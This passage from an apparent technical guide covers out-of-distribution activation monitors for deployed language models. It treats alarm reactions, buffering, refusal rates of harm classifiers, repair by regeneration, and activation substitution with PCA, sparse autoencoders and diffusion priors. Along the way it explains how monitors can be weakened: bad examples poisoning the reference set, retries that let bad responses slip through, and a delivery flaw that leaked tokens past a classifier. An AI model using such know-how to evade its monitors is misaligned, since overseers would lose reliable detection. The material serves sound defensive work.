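The score falls just as much for anything else that deviates in the same direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. MOOD's Swahili conversations are all harmless, so an operator can't tell from its unchanged recall whether the monitor still catches harmful ones. Adding an example changes a nearest-neighbour score only for activations close to that example.

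Mistaken verdicts have the same effect. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of the 450 true alarms, and the operator adds every accepted response, 22 or 23 bad responses enter the reference set each day. That is about as many as the Swahili examples that made such a difference, so a group of similar bad responses could soon look normal. Ganguly and colleagues started with a reference set that already contained bad text. Their "safe" examples were the preferred answers from a dataset of human judgements, and many of these answers contained profanity. No method they tried did much better than chance at separating them from the rejected answers.

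A cautious update has several steps:

1. Group similar alarms and have a second reviewer read a sample from each harmless group.
2. Add a limited number from each group, and keep others aside to check that false alarms fall.
3. Recalibrate the threshold, because the new reference set changes every score.
4. Run the collection of known bad responses through the old and new versions, including bad responses in any newly added language.
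5. Keep the old version in case recall has fallen.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee future recall, and a fixed score may fail against a system that someone has optimised to satisfy it.

Confirmed bad responses belong in the guard model's training data. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original set plus six of the seven failure types, then tested it on the seventh. Recall rose from 37% to 82% for scheming and from 3% to 41% for hidden tool calls, but only from 0% to 2% for insecure code. Training a guard model on past failures therefore helps it catch some new types of failure but makes little difference for others.

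## Stopping, refusing or regenerating after an alarm

Stopping, refusing or regenerating after an alarm changes the text a user receives without editing the model's activations. If the operator in the logging example did this, each of the 9,990 daily false alarms would affect a user.

### Four reactions to an alarm

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a contract and e-mail the summary to a colleague. The alarm comes at token 212 of what would have been a 500-token response. To send the e-mail, the model has to write a tool call, which is structured text that separate software reads and carries out.

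| Reaction | What the user sees | Text already sent | Half-written tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and show the partial text | The first 211 tokens and a notice | Stays on the screen | The service discards it |
| Withhold the text and refuse | A refusal message | The service can remove it from the screen, but the user may have read it | The service discards it |
| Roll back and regenerate | A pause, then a new continuation | Changes in front of the user if the rollback reaches it | The service discards it, and the model may write it again |
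| Hand over | An answer from another model, or a wait for a person | Stays, or the new answer replaces it | The service discards it and tells whoever takes over |

A half-written tool call to send an e-mail has no effect outside the model, so the service can safely discard it. If the service doesn't record that it discarded the call, the model may later tell the user that it sent the e-mail. Once the software has started to send the e-mail, the service has to record that the call went out, because a regenerated response might otherwise send it again.

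Showing the partial text preserves the most work after a false alarm, but an incomplete answer can mislead. The contract summary might end before the penalty clause, or medical advice before the warning. The notice should therefore make clear that the answer is incomplete.

Refusing is the only one of the four reactions that gives the user no answer. Harmless text triggers most OOD alarms, so a refusal that accuses the user of a violation would usually be wrong. Saying that the system can't answer the request reliably is more accurate.

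To roll back, the service deletes the most recent tokens and their cached attention keys and values, then lets the model continue from the earlier point. If the prompt itself is unfamiliar, for example because it is in Swahili, the new attempt will probably trigger another alarm.

Each retry also gives a bad response another chance to pass the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 45% of bad responses, the service allows three retries, and every new attempt is bad too. If detection were independent between attempts, a bad response would get through in 1 − 0.45⁴ = 96% of cases, compared with 55% if the service refused at the first alarm. The real figure will be lower because some new attempts will be harmless, but the added risk is a good reason to allow only one or two retries.

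Anthropic's Claude service passes some flagged requests to another model. The alarms come from classifiers trained to recognise harm or misuse. According to Anthropic, a flagged message to its Opus 5 model goes to a less capable model by default. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or choose the other model. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, passes some biology requests to Opus 5, including questions about virology and toxicology. Anthropic reports that a safeguards update reduced biology-related handovers by about 85% in its own tests.

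For an OOD alarm, the second model should be one whose reference set covers the request. A person can judge the request better, but the user has to wait, and the service needs enough staff for its busiest hour.

### Buffering

A service that streams text shows each token as soon as the model generates it, so the user has already seen the earlier text when the monitor raises an alarm. A buffer holds back the newest tokens until the monitor has scored several more.

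If the model writes 50 tokens per second, a 50-token buffer delays the first visible word by one second. The rest follows at normal speed. The service can release the tokens still in the buffer as soon as the response is complete, so the full answer arrives no later than it would without a buffer.

In this example, a bad passage begins at token 160 and the alarm comes at token 212:

| Tokens held back | Wait for the first word | Bad tokens the user sees |
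|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 52 |
| 25 | 0.5 seconds | 27 |
| 50 | 1 second | 2 |
| 100 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| Whole response (500) | 10 seconds | 0 |

A 100-token buffer withholds the bad passage, but the user has already seen the first 111 tokens. The service can refuse as if the model had written nothing only if it buffers the whole response.

The right buffer size depends on how quickly the counting rule raises an alarm. The rule that Shu and colleagues recommend needs at least 38 tokens after the score first crosses the threshold, which takes about 0.8 seconds at about 50 tokens per second. An operator can run known bad responses through the monitor, measure the gap between the start of each bad passage and the alarm, and choose a buffer that covers most of the gaps. If scoring lags behind generation, the buffer has to cover that delay as well.

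Holding back the text of a tool call adds almost no delay, because the software can't act until the call is complete. The service can therefore check every finished call before it runs.

The system that delivers the model's output to users needs testing too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw that let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. This flaw explained one tester's report that had at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier. An operator can find such errors by triggering artificial alarms and counting the tokens that still reach the user.

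### Selective generation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, which Ren and colleagues presented at ICLR 2023, applied the idea of declining unfamiliar inputs to models that summarise or translate text. They trace the general idea to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition and to later work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In selective generation, a system predicts the quality of an output and shows it only if the predicted quality is high enough.

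One of their examples shows why this is useful. They trained a summariser on BBC news and gave it CNN articles. A common failure was returning "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

Their OOD score averages the activations over all tokens of the input or the output and compares two Mahalanobis distances:

relative score = distance to the training domain − distance to general text

A positive score means that the text fits the general collection better than the training domain. This corrects for texts that are far from everything. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the relative score for the input had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.651 for the plain distance. The relative score for the output reached 0.958, but the service would have to buffer the whole summary, because it can compute that score only after the model has finished writing.

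A model can still produce good outputs from unfamiliar inputs, so Ren and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict output quality. Human raters graded 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 each from BBC news, CNN/Daily Mail news, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC news only | All four sources |
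|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative OOD score of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The OOD score is almost no help in identifying poor summaries of ordinary news. It is more useful when the inputs come from different sources, because summaries of the unfamiliar sources tend to be worse. The combined score adds the percentile ranks of the two scores because their scales differ.

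A quality-versus-abstention curve shows what a service gains by declining the outputs with the worst scores. To draw it, the operator removes the worst-scoring share α of the outputs and calculates the average quality of the rest, then repeats this for larger values of α. Suppose five summaries, ordered from the least to the most anomalous, have ratings of 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2:

| Share declined (α) | Remaining ratings | Average | Average with a perfect score |
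|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5, 3, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 5, 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Random removal would leave the average at 3.0, so a good curve rises early and steeply. The curve doesn't show the loss from declining good outputs. At 60%, for example, the service has declined a summary rated 4 and kept one rated 3.

For summaries, the combined score gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. At abstention rates up to 30%, the service would decline mostly summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues, and few of BBC, CNN or Daily Mail articles. But Reddit stories and chat dialogues made up half of the rated examples, so a service with mostly ordinary traffic would be declining ordinary requests long before it reached 30%.

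For a service that declines only 1% of outputs, the results at low abstention rates matter most. In the translation tests, the OOD score beat perplexity only when the system declined more than about 65% of the outputs, and perplexity was better below that. An operator of such a service therefore shouldn't assume that the OOD score is the better guide to quality.

### How often harm classifiers refuse real traffic

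The best published figures on false refusals come from Anthropic's classifiers for harmful content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These figures show how much refusal rates vary between versions of one approach, but they can't predict the rates of an OOD monitor because the classifiers don't produce OOD scores.

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype for an attack contest and set it to be strict. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study says this increase was not statistically significant. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when the team used it with the prototype's broader weapons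 rules, so the range of forbidden topics made a large difference.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its system on real traffic for one month, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, a form of monitor-only mode. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The next table applies these rates to the hypothetical service and counts each refusal as one lost response.

| System | Refusal figure | Refusals per million responses |
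|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 improved method, broad weapons rules | About 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 improved method, chemical-weapons rules | 0.38 points added | 3,800 |
| 2026 system | 0.05% | 500 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists a production refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older design, and the drop from that figure is about 32%. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.05% also counts every refused query, including any that were harmful.

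The low refusal rate depends on a second check. The first stage, a probe on the model's activations, escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. In the hypothetical service, that would mean 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals a day. Halting the response at every first-stage flag would have produced 110 times as many refusals. An OOD monitor needs a second check even more before its flags can lead to refusals.

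### Regenerating mathematics solutions

Regenerating may seem gentler than refusing, since a false refusal leaves the user without an answer. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) tests regeneration on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model stored at 4 bits per number. The monitor checks for repetition and unusual uncertainty in the token probabilities and does not read activations.

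The monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens and compares each score with those of reference windows at a similar position in the text. It adds up the evidence with a rule similar to CUSUM. After an alarm, the system takes four steps:

1. It finds the point where the running sum was last reset and goes back another 64 tokens.
2. It deletes everything after that point and restores the model's and the monitor's earlier state.
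3. It generates again at a lower sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, with a penalty on repeated words and a ban on suspicious phrases.
4. It allows at most three new attempts.

The team tested the model on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, using three random seeds for each. Without the monitor, the model solved 821 of 1,500 (54.73%). With it, the model solved 846 (56.40%). The system intervened in 339 solutions (22.6%). It corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 25. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy is 0.47 to 2.80 percentage points.

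The model generated 5.14% more tokens in total, but the system later deleted nearly all of the extra tokens, so the final solutions were only 0.29% longer. The number of solutions that hit the length limit rose from 2 to 18.

A second experiment shows how much depends on the repair made after an alarm. On one seed, the team kept the monitor the same and varied the repair. With every repair, 107 of the 500 problems triggered an alarm.

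| Repair after the alarm | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 276 |
| Full method | 281 |
| Full method, always going back 1,024 tokens | 284 |
| Go back only | 270 |
| Go back and lower the temperature | 274 |
| Go back and penalise repetition | 261 |
| Go back and ban suspicious phrases | 277 |

Depending on the response, the same alarms led to between 15 fewer and 8 more solved problems. Most of these differences are too small to be reliable, but the repetition penalty alone was significantly worse than the full method. The version that always goes back 1,024 tokens would be hard to use in a chat service because, at 50 tokens per second, the service would have to hold back about 20 seconds of text to hide the change from the user.

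The method didn't produce the same gain on Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems. Ettifouri and colleagues recalibrated the alarm threshold from 11.4 to 47.7, and the share of solutions with an intervention fell to 4.6%. The system corrected two wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong, while the model generated 2.10% more tokens. The researchers suggest that the model lacked the ability to solve many of these problems, so a new attempt wouldn't help, but they didn't test this.

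The high intervention rate on MATH-500 may also have been partly due to calibration. The team checked that threshold on only 62 sound solutions, three of which triggered an alarm, so the real false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 12%. They checked the Omni-MATH threshold on 299 solutions, 14 of which triggered an alarm.

Generating five solutions to every problem and taking the most common answer was simpler and worked much better. It solved 70% of the problems on the same seed, using about 4.8 times as many tokens as the full method. An operator who can use that many tokens may not need an alarm for questions with one short answer.

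### Repairing corrupted arithmetic

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong value. The alarm was a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on labelled examples of such errors. It separated corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five models tested.

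The same probe couldn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Among the corrupted problems, it separated those where the corruption made the final answer wrong from the others with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53, which is about chance. The model sometimes reached the right answer despite the wrong value, and it solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.

Goel and colleagues compared three repairs after an alarm. The first adds an instruction to recheck the earlier work. The second replaces the previous step with a newly generated one. The third samples several versions of the next step and keeps the one the probe rates least like an error. The totals below sum their figures for five kinds of error in 65 corrupted problems, all on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

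| Repair | Wrong answers rescued | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and choose one | 4 | 1 |

The paper's abstract describes both rewriting and the recheck instruction as repairs that break about as many answers as they fix, but in the detailed results the recheck instruction changed nothing.

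All 65 problems contained a real error, so false alarms don't explain the 16 correct answers that rewriting made wrong. In those cases, the model had already found the correct answer despite the error. When the corrupted value had the wrong unit, rewriting corrected seven answers and made one wrong, but when the error concerned a percentage, it corrected two and made four wrong. Each kind of error had only 9 to 16 examples, so these differences may be due to chance.

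On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several next steps corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. It took roughly ten times the usual computation.

Rewriting the previous step cut the probe's alarm rate from 96–100% of problems to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. A lower score after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the answer has improved. The same is true when an OOD monitor accepts a regenerated response because its score is now below the threshold.

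### Correcting stereotypes during reasoning

In *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026) tested a signal that measured the wrong thing for half of its inputs. They used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Each question comes in an ambiguous version, where the text lacks the information needed to answer, and a disambiguated version, where the text provides it.

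After each reasoning step, their "white-box" signal is the model's probability for the answer that matches a stereotype minus its probability for "not enough information", or zero if the difference is negative. A CUSUM rule adds up these values, and an alarm inserts a message asking the model to reconsider. The signal uses the model's output probabilities, so it isn't an OOD score either.

On ambiguous questions, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 9.9 percentage points for all six open models. On disambiguated questions, it fell by 1.9 to 15.6 points for five of the models and did not change significantly for the sixth. The correction turned 3,112 correct answers to disambiguated questions into wrong ones and fixed 761 wrong answers.

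The correct answer to a disambiguated question sometimes matches a stereotype. In one case, the text stated that a son had been caught drinking and driving. The model repeated this evidence, and the signal rose to its maximum of 1. After the correction, the model changed its correct answer to "not enough information". A different threshold would not have solved the problem. When Kim and colleagues searched for better settings on one model, the answers to held-out questions stayed the same.

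They also tested a "black-box" signal, where a language model rates each reasoning step for reliance on stereotypes. On 252 disambiguated questions, the hosted model gpt-4o-mini had the following accuracy:

| Reaction | Accuracy | Corrections per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 0 |
| A reminder at fixed intervals | 82.9% | 1.00 |
| A correction after a black-box alarm | 90.1% | 0.60 |

For these questions, doing nothing was at least as good as reacting to the alarm, though Kim and colleagues emphasise that the alarm avoided most of the damage done by fixed reminders. On ambiguous questions, accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, but this gain disappeared when a separate model did the rating. The comparison with fixed reminders doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the messages also differed.

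Corrections can also use up the steps a model needs to finish its answer. One reasoning model failed to finish within the step limit on 8.5% of disambiguated questions with a white-box alarm, compared with 4.5% of those without one. The accuracy figures exclude unfinished answers. Counting them as wrong would increase that model's accuracy loss from 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

### When a repair does more good than harm

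In all three studies, the repair could spoil correct answers, so the result depended partly on how many correct answers the alarm selected. The model in the MATH-500 test got 45% of the problems wrong on its own, so there were many wrong answers to repair. On the disambiguated BBQ questions, the six models were right 72% to 90% of the time before any correction. In the hypothetical service, 99.9% of responses are acceptable.

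Suppose a repair fixes a share r of the bad responses that trigger an alarm and spoils a share b of the acceptable ones. With the 450 true and 9,990 false alarms a day from the logging example, the net gain is

450r − 9,990b

If the repair fixes half of the bad responses, it gains 225 acceptable ones, so it does more harm than good if it spoils more than 2.25% of the responses that were already acceptable. If it fixes every bad response, the limit is still only 4.5%. The second check left 405 true and about 500 false alarms, so a repair used after it that fixes half of the bad responses could spoil up to 40% of the acceptable ones and still break even.

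If the service buffers enough of its output, refusing after an alarm blocks every response that triggers one, whether bad or acceptable. The service loses about 22 good answers for each bad one it blocks without the second check, and about 1.2 with it. Losing 22 might be reasonable to block instructions for making a weapon, where one bad answer can do far more damage than 22 refusals, but it would be hard to defend for errors in a recipe.

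An operator can estimate r and b from logged alarms before any user is affected. For each alarm, the model continues the response once with the repair and once without, and reviewers judge both versions without knowing which was repaired. They should count corrected and spoiled responses separately, because a net gain of five could mean five corrected and none spoiled, or 21 corrected and 16 spoiled. Applying the same repair at random points shows whether the alarm contributes anything, provided the random repairs are as frequent as the real ones. In the MATH-500 test they were less frequent, and the random control intervened in only 9.4% of solutions.

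## Computing an in-distribution substitute and measuring what it loses

An operator can replace a flagged activation instead of stopping or regenerating the response. This requires a method for converting the activation into one that looks in-distribution, and a way to measure how much of the original content the conversion removes.

### The nearest ordinary activation depends on the distance

An obvious substitute is the closest activation that the monitor would accept, but "closest" depends on how the operator measures distance. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated numbers with mean μ = (0, 0) and variances of 100 and 1, so Σ = diag(100, 1). The monitor accepts squared Mahalanobis distances up to 9, and the model produces h = (10, 4). Its squared distance is

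10²/100 + 4²/1 = 17

The first number is one standard deviation from the mean and adds 1 to this total, while the second is four standard deviations away and adds 16.

By Mahalanobis distance, the nearest accepted point lies on the straight line from h to the mean:

h′ = μ + √(τ / s(h)) · (h − μ)

Here τ is the limit and s(h) is the squared score. The square root of 9/17 is 0.728, which gives h′ = (7.28, 2.91).

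The nearest accepted point by Euclidean (straight-line) distance is (9.96, 2.83). The operator finds it by multiplying each number in the original activation by 1/(1 + λ/σ²), where σ² is that number's variance and λ is the value that brings the score down to exactly 9. Here λ is about 0.41.

| Substitute | Change in first number | Change in second number | Euclidean distance from h | Mahalanobis distance from h |
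|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7.28, 2.91) | −2.72 | −1.09 | 2.93 | 1.12 |
| (9.96, 2.83) | −0.04 | −1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The Mahalanobis version shrinks both numbers by 27%, although the first needed no correction. If the first number encoded the topic of the response, shrinking it would weaken that information. The Euclidean version makes nearly all of its change in the direction where ordinary activations vary little. This does less damage here, but a low-variance direction can still encode an important detail.

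Both substitutes lie exactly at the threshold, so they are as unusual as an activation can be without being flagged. The activation in the log entry described earlier scored 5,310 against a threshold of 5,020. The Mahalanobis correction would keep 97% of its deviation from the mean, so the correction may change the output very little.

Moving an activation further towards the mean lowers its score without making it more realistic. The mean has a score of 0, while ordinary activations in Llama 8B have squared scores of around 4,096, so the mean resembles none of them. A distance limit doesn't describe what real activations look like inside the accepted region, but methods that learn from the reference set can capture more of this.

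### Projection onto principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the reference activations vary most. To compute a substitute, the operator takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the flagged activation.
2. Measure how far the result extends along each of the k leading directions, and discard everything else.
3. Rebuild the vector from those k measurements and add the mean.

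With k = 1, the activation (10, 4) becomes (10, 0). This removes the anomaly, but the projection also sets the second number of every ordinary activation to zero. It leaves (100, 0) unchanged, even though that activation has a squared score of 100.

Operators often choose k so that the components explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 99%. This rule can fail badly for language models, because a few activation entries take enormous values, called "massive activations", at certain tokens, often the first one. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along the first principal component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that component alone would satisfy the 99% rule, so the projection would discard all other variation.

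Delisle and Tan therefore measured how much of the variance outside the first component each method failed to reproduce. Each method could use 64 numbers per token.

| Method | Range over nine models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, the same 64 components for every token | 34% to 74% | 69% |
| PCA, the 64 largest components for each token | 21% to 64% | 59% |
| SAE, 64 active features | 12% to 32% | 25% |

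An operator can keep more than 64 components with little extra computation. But each extra component adds a direction in which anomalies can survive the projection, and with all 4,096 the projection changes nothing.

### Reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained compute a substitute as follows:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(h − b) + c))

g(h) = b + Dz

The matrix W and the vectors b and c turn the activation into one strength per feature. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each column of D is a feature's direction, so Dz is the sum of the selected directions, each multiplied by its strength.

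Suppose an SAE for the two-number example has learned the directions (0.98, 0.20) and (0, 1), also uses them in W, and keeps only one feature. With b and c at zero, the strengths for h = (10, 4) are 10.6 and 4. The SAE keeps the first and returns 10.6 × (0.98, 0.20) = (10.39, 2.12), which has a squared score of 5.6. This point is within the limit, but its straight-line distance from h is 1.92, compared with 1.17 for the nearest accepted point. Because the training objective doesn't include the monitor's limit, another reconstruction could exceed it, so the monitor should score each substitute before using it.

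Massive activations can also make a poor SAE look excellent. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but that equals 33% of the variance outside the first component, which was only 0.112% of the total. An operator choosing an SAE should therefore ask for its error outside the first component. For the released Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs, that error was only 2% to 5% higher than the total error. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times as high as the total error, though most of this gap disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded tokens with extreme activations.

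To fix this, they remove the first component before the SAE processes the activation and add it back afterwards. This frees capacity, because a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 features on that one component for tokens with massive activations. But any anomaly along the first component is also added back unchanged, so an operator monitoring for OOD activations needs a separate limit for that component.

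The features that an SAE drops may also be weak evidence of why an activation was unusual. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's loss had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. The reconstruction is therefore more useful to log than the list of features.

### Noising and denoising with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. The Generative Latent Prior (GLP) of Luo and colleagues does this for activations. In training, it receives a mixture of an ordinary activation a and a random vector ε:

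z = (1 − t)a + tε

The noise level t lies between 0 and 1. From the mixture and t alone, the network learns to predict the difference ε − a, which shows the direction from the activation to the noise. Following the prediction backwards from pure noise, at t = 1, produces a new activation. A correction starts partway, from a noisy version of an existing activation:

1. **Standardise.** Subtract each entry's average over the training activations and divide by its standard deviation.
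2. **Add noise.** Draw ε from a standard Gaussian distribution and compute z = 0.5h + 0.5ε.
3. **Denoise.** Lower t from 0.5 to 0 in small steps. At each step, the network predicts the difference u, and z becomes z + (t_next − t)u.
4. **Restore the scale.** Multiply each entry by its standard deviation and add its average.

The stated setting is 20 steps, but the published code lists 20 noise levels including both endpoints, so it takes 19 steps and runs the network 19 times.

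The two-number example shows the effect of a perfect denoiser on independent Gaussian numbers. Standardising turns (10, 4) into (1, 4). At t = 0.5, mixtures made from ordinary activations have a variance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the denoiser has to multiply by √2 to restore a variance of 1. Two random draws give very different results:

| Noise ε | Mixture | After denoising | Scale restored | Squared score |
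|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.6) | (0.6, 1.7) | (0.85, 2.40) | (8.5, 2.40) | 6.5 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3.54) | (0, 3.54) | 12.5 |

The second substitute still exceeds the limit, and it has lost the first number, which was ordinary to begin with. For a general noise level, the standardised result is

((1 − t)h + tε) / √((1 − t)² + t²)

More noise gives a stronger correction and keeps less of the original:

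| Noise level t | Weight of the original | Weight of the noise | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

At t = 1, the average score equals that of ordinary activations, but the result has nothing to do with the text.

This example exaggerates the loss because its two numbers are independent, so neither helps to recover the other. In a real activation, many entries are related, so the network can recover much of what the noise hides.

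*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model without adding random noise. It moves an activation partway back towards noise under one text description, then forward again under another. The further back the activation goes, the more of it the model regenerates. If both descriptions were the same, an exact calculation would return the original activation, including any anomaly. In the GLP method, therefore, the random noise removes the unusual detail, along with some of the ordinary detail.

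### Why the result is plausible but not nearest

The denoiser returns a realistic activation that is compatible with the noisy mixture. Many activations qualify, and the method doesn't search for the one closest to the original. It can also favour some kinds of content over others.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, found such a bias in ESM-2, a model whose tokens are amino acids instead of words. They masked 10% of each protein and had the model fill the gaps, repeating this 30 times, with and without a GLP correction at noise level 0.7. In one test, the correction was the only change they made to the activations. Without it, water-repelling proteins moved by −0.28 points and water-attracting proteins by +0.35, both towards the middle of the water-repellency scale. With it, both became more water-repelling, by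 0.54 and 1.15 points respectively.

Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the shift to the amino-acid mix that the GLP treats as typical. A language model might similarly drift towards common words or topics. An operator can check for this by comparing the vocabulary of the model's responses in ordinary conversations with and without the substitute.

Hinjos and Urcelay also pushed activations outside the ordinary range and used the GLP's training loss as an anomaly score. The score was 0.869 for real activations and 1.743 after the strongest push. One correction reduced it to 0.944, removing about 91% of the excess. The same network made and scored the correction, so a separate score would be stronger evidence. When they fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, the corrected ones produced activations no more typical than the uncorrected ones.

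A plausible activation can also keep harmful content. Luo and colleagues developed the GLP to improve steering, which adds a vector to activations to produce a chosen trait. In one test, they steered the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B towards an "evil" persona, then used the GLP to correct the steered activations. At the same level of fluency, the responses expressed the trait more strongly with the correction. In the protein experiments, the correction also widened the gap between proteins steered towards and away from water-repelling amino acids, from 0.08 to 1.58 points at one moderate steering strength.

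When used for steering, the method is meant to keep the intended content, but this is a risk in a safety monitor. If a harmful response is unusual mainly because its activations are distorted, correcting them could make garbled harmful text readable.

### Measuring the loss on ordinary text

A substitute should barely affect activations that needed no repair. The usual test is delta LM loss. The language-modelling loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Researchers measure it on ordinary text, replace the activations with reconstructions, measure it again and subtract:

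delta LM loss = loss with replacements − original loss

Luo and colleagues did this with 2,048 web texts of up to 128 tokens. At a middle layer of Llama 8B, they replaced the activation of every token except special markers, such as the one that opens a document. For comparison, they used an existing SAE from Llama Scope.

| Model | Substitute | Delta LM loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
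| Llama 8B, base | SAE | 0.198 | 21.8% |
| Llama 8B, base | Diffusion (GLP) | 0.051 | 5.3% |
| Llama 8B, instruct | SAE | 0.222 | 24.9% |
| Llama 8B, instruct | Diffusion (GLP) | 0.086 | 9.0% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A loss increase of 0.198 multiplies perplexity by e^0.198 ≈ 1.22, so a perplexity of 10 would rise to about 12.2. The original table's caption labels the differences as increases in perplexity, but the accompanying text defines them as increases in loss, which is the standard meaning.

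Both the GLP and the SAE were trained on activations from the base model. Luo and colleagues describe the decline on the instruct version as minor, but the language model's added loss rose by about two-thirds with the GLP, compared with an eighth with the SAE. The test text also came from the web. A chat service should repeat the measurement on its own conversations, and preferably train the GLP or SAE on them.

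These averages come from replacing nearly every activation. An operator who replaces only the flagged ones would change far fewer, but those are the least like the substitute's training data.

### How realistic the substitutes are as a group

The Fréchet distance compares two collections of activations by their means and covariance matrices. A lower value means the collections are more alike, but even the distance between two samples of real activations isn't exactly zero. Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated or reconstructed activations with 50,000 real ones.

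| Collection compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| GLP samples (largest model for each) | 0.53 | 5.93 |

The GLP started from pure noise and took 1,000 steps, while the SAE had the advantage of starting from real activations. The GLP still did better on both models, though only modestly on Llama 8B.

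This measure can't detect whether a substitute fits its own token. If an operator shuffled real activations among unrelated texts, the collection would still be perfectly realistic, but every response would be ruined. Delta LM loss is therefore the more relevant test for substitution.

### The cost of SAE replacement in nine models

Researchers first replaced activations with SAE reconstructions to evaluate the SAEs, not to repair responses. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a small one-layer model. The replacement added 21% as much loss as setting the same activations to zero, and a larger SAE reduced this to 5.5%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. This raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

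Delisle and Tan report directly comparable figures for nine open models. They trained each SAE on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, inserted it at a middle layer, and measured the loss on about 18,000 next-token predictions. The next table shows the added loss for standard SAEs and for those that pass the first principal component through unchanged.

| Model | Standard SAE | First component passed through | Rise in perplexity, standard SAE |
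|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 0.175 | 19.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 0.147 | 17.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 11.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 12.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 9.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 8.4% |

Larger models don't necessarily lose less from the substitution. Pythia-6.9B lost the most, more than twice as much as Pythia-1.4B. Passing the first component through helped every model, but only Qwen-2.5-7B improved greatly, losing 44% less.

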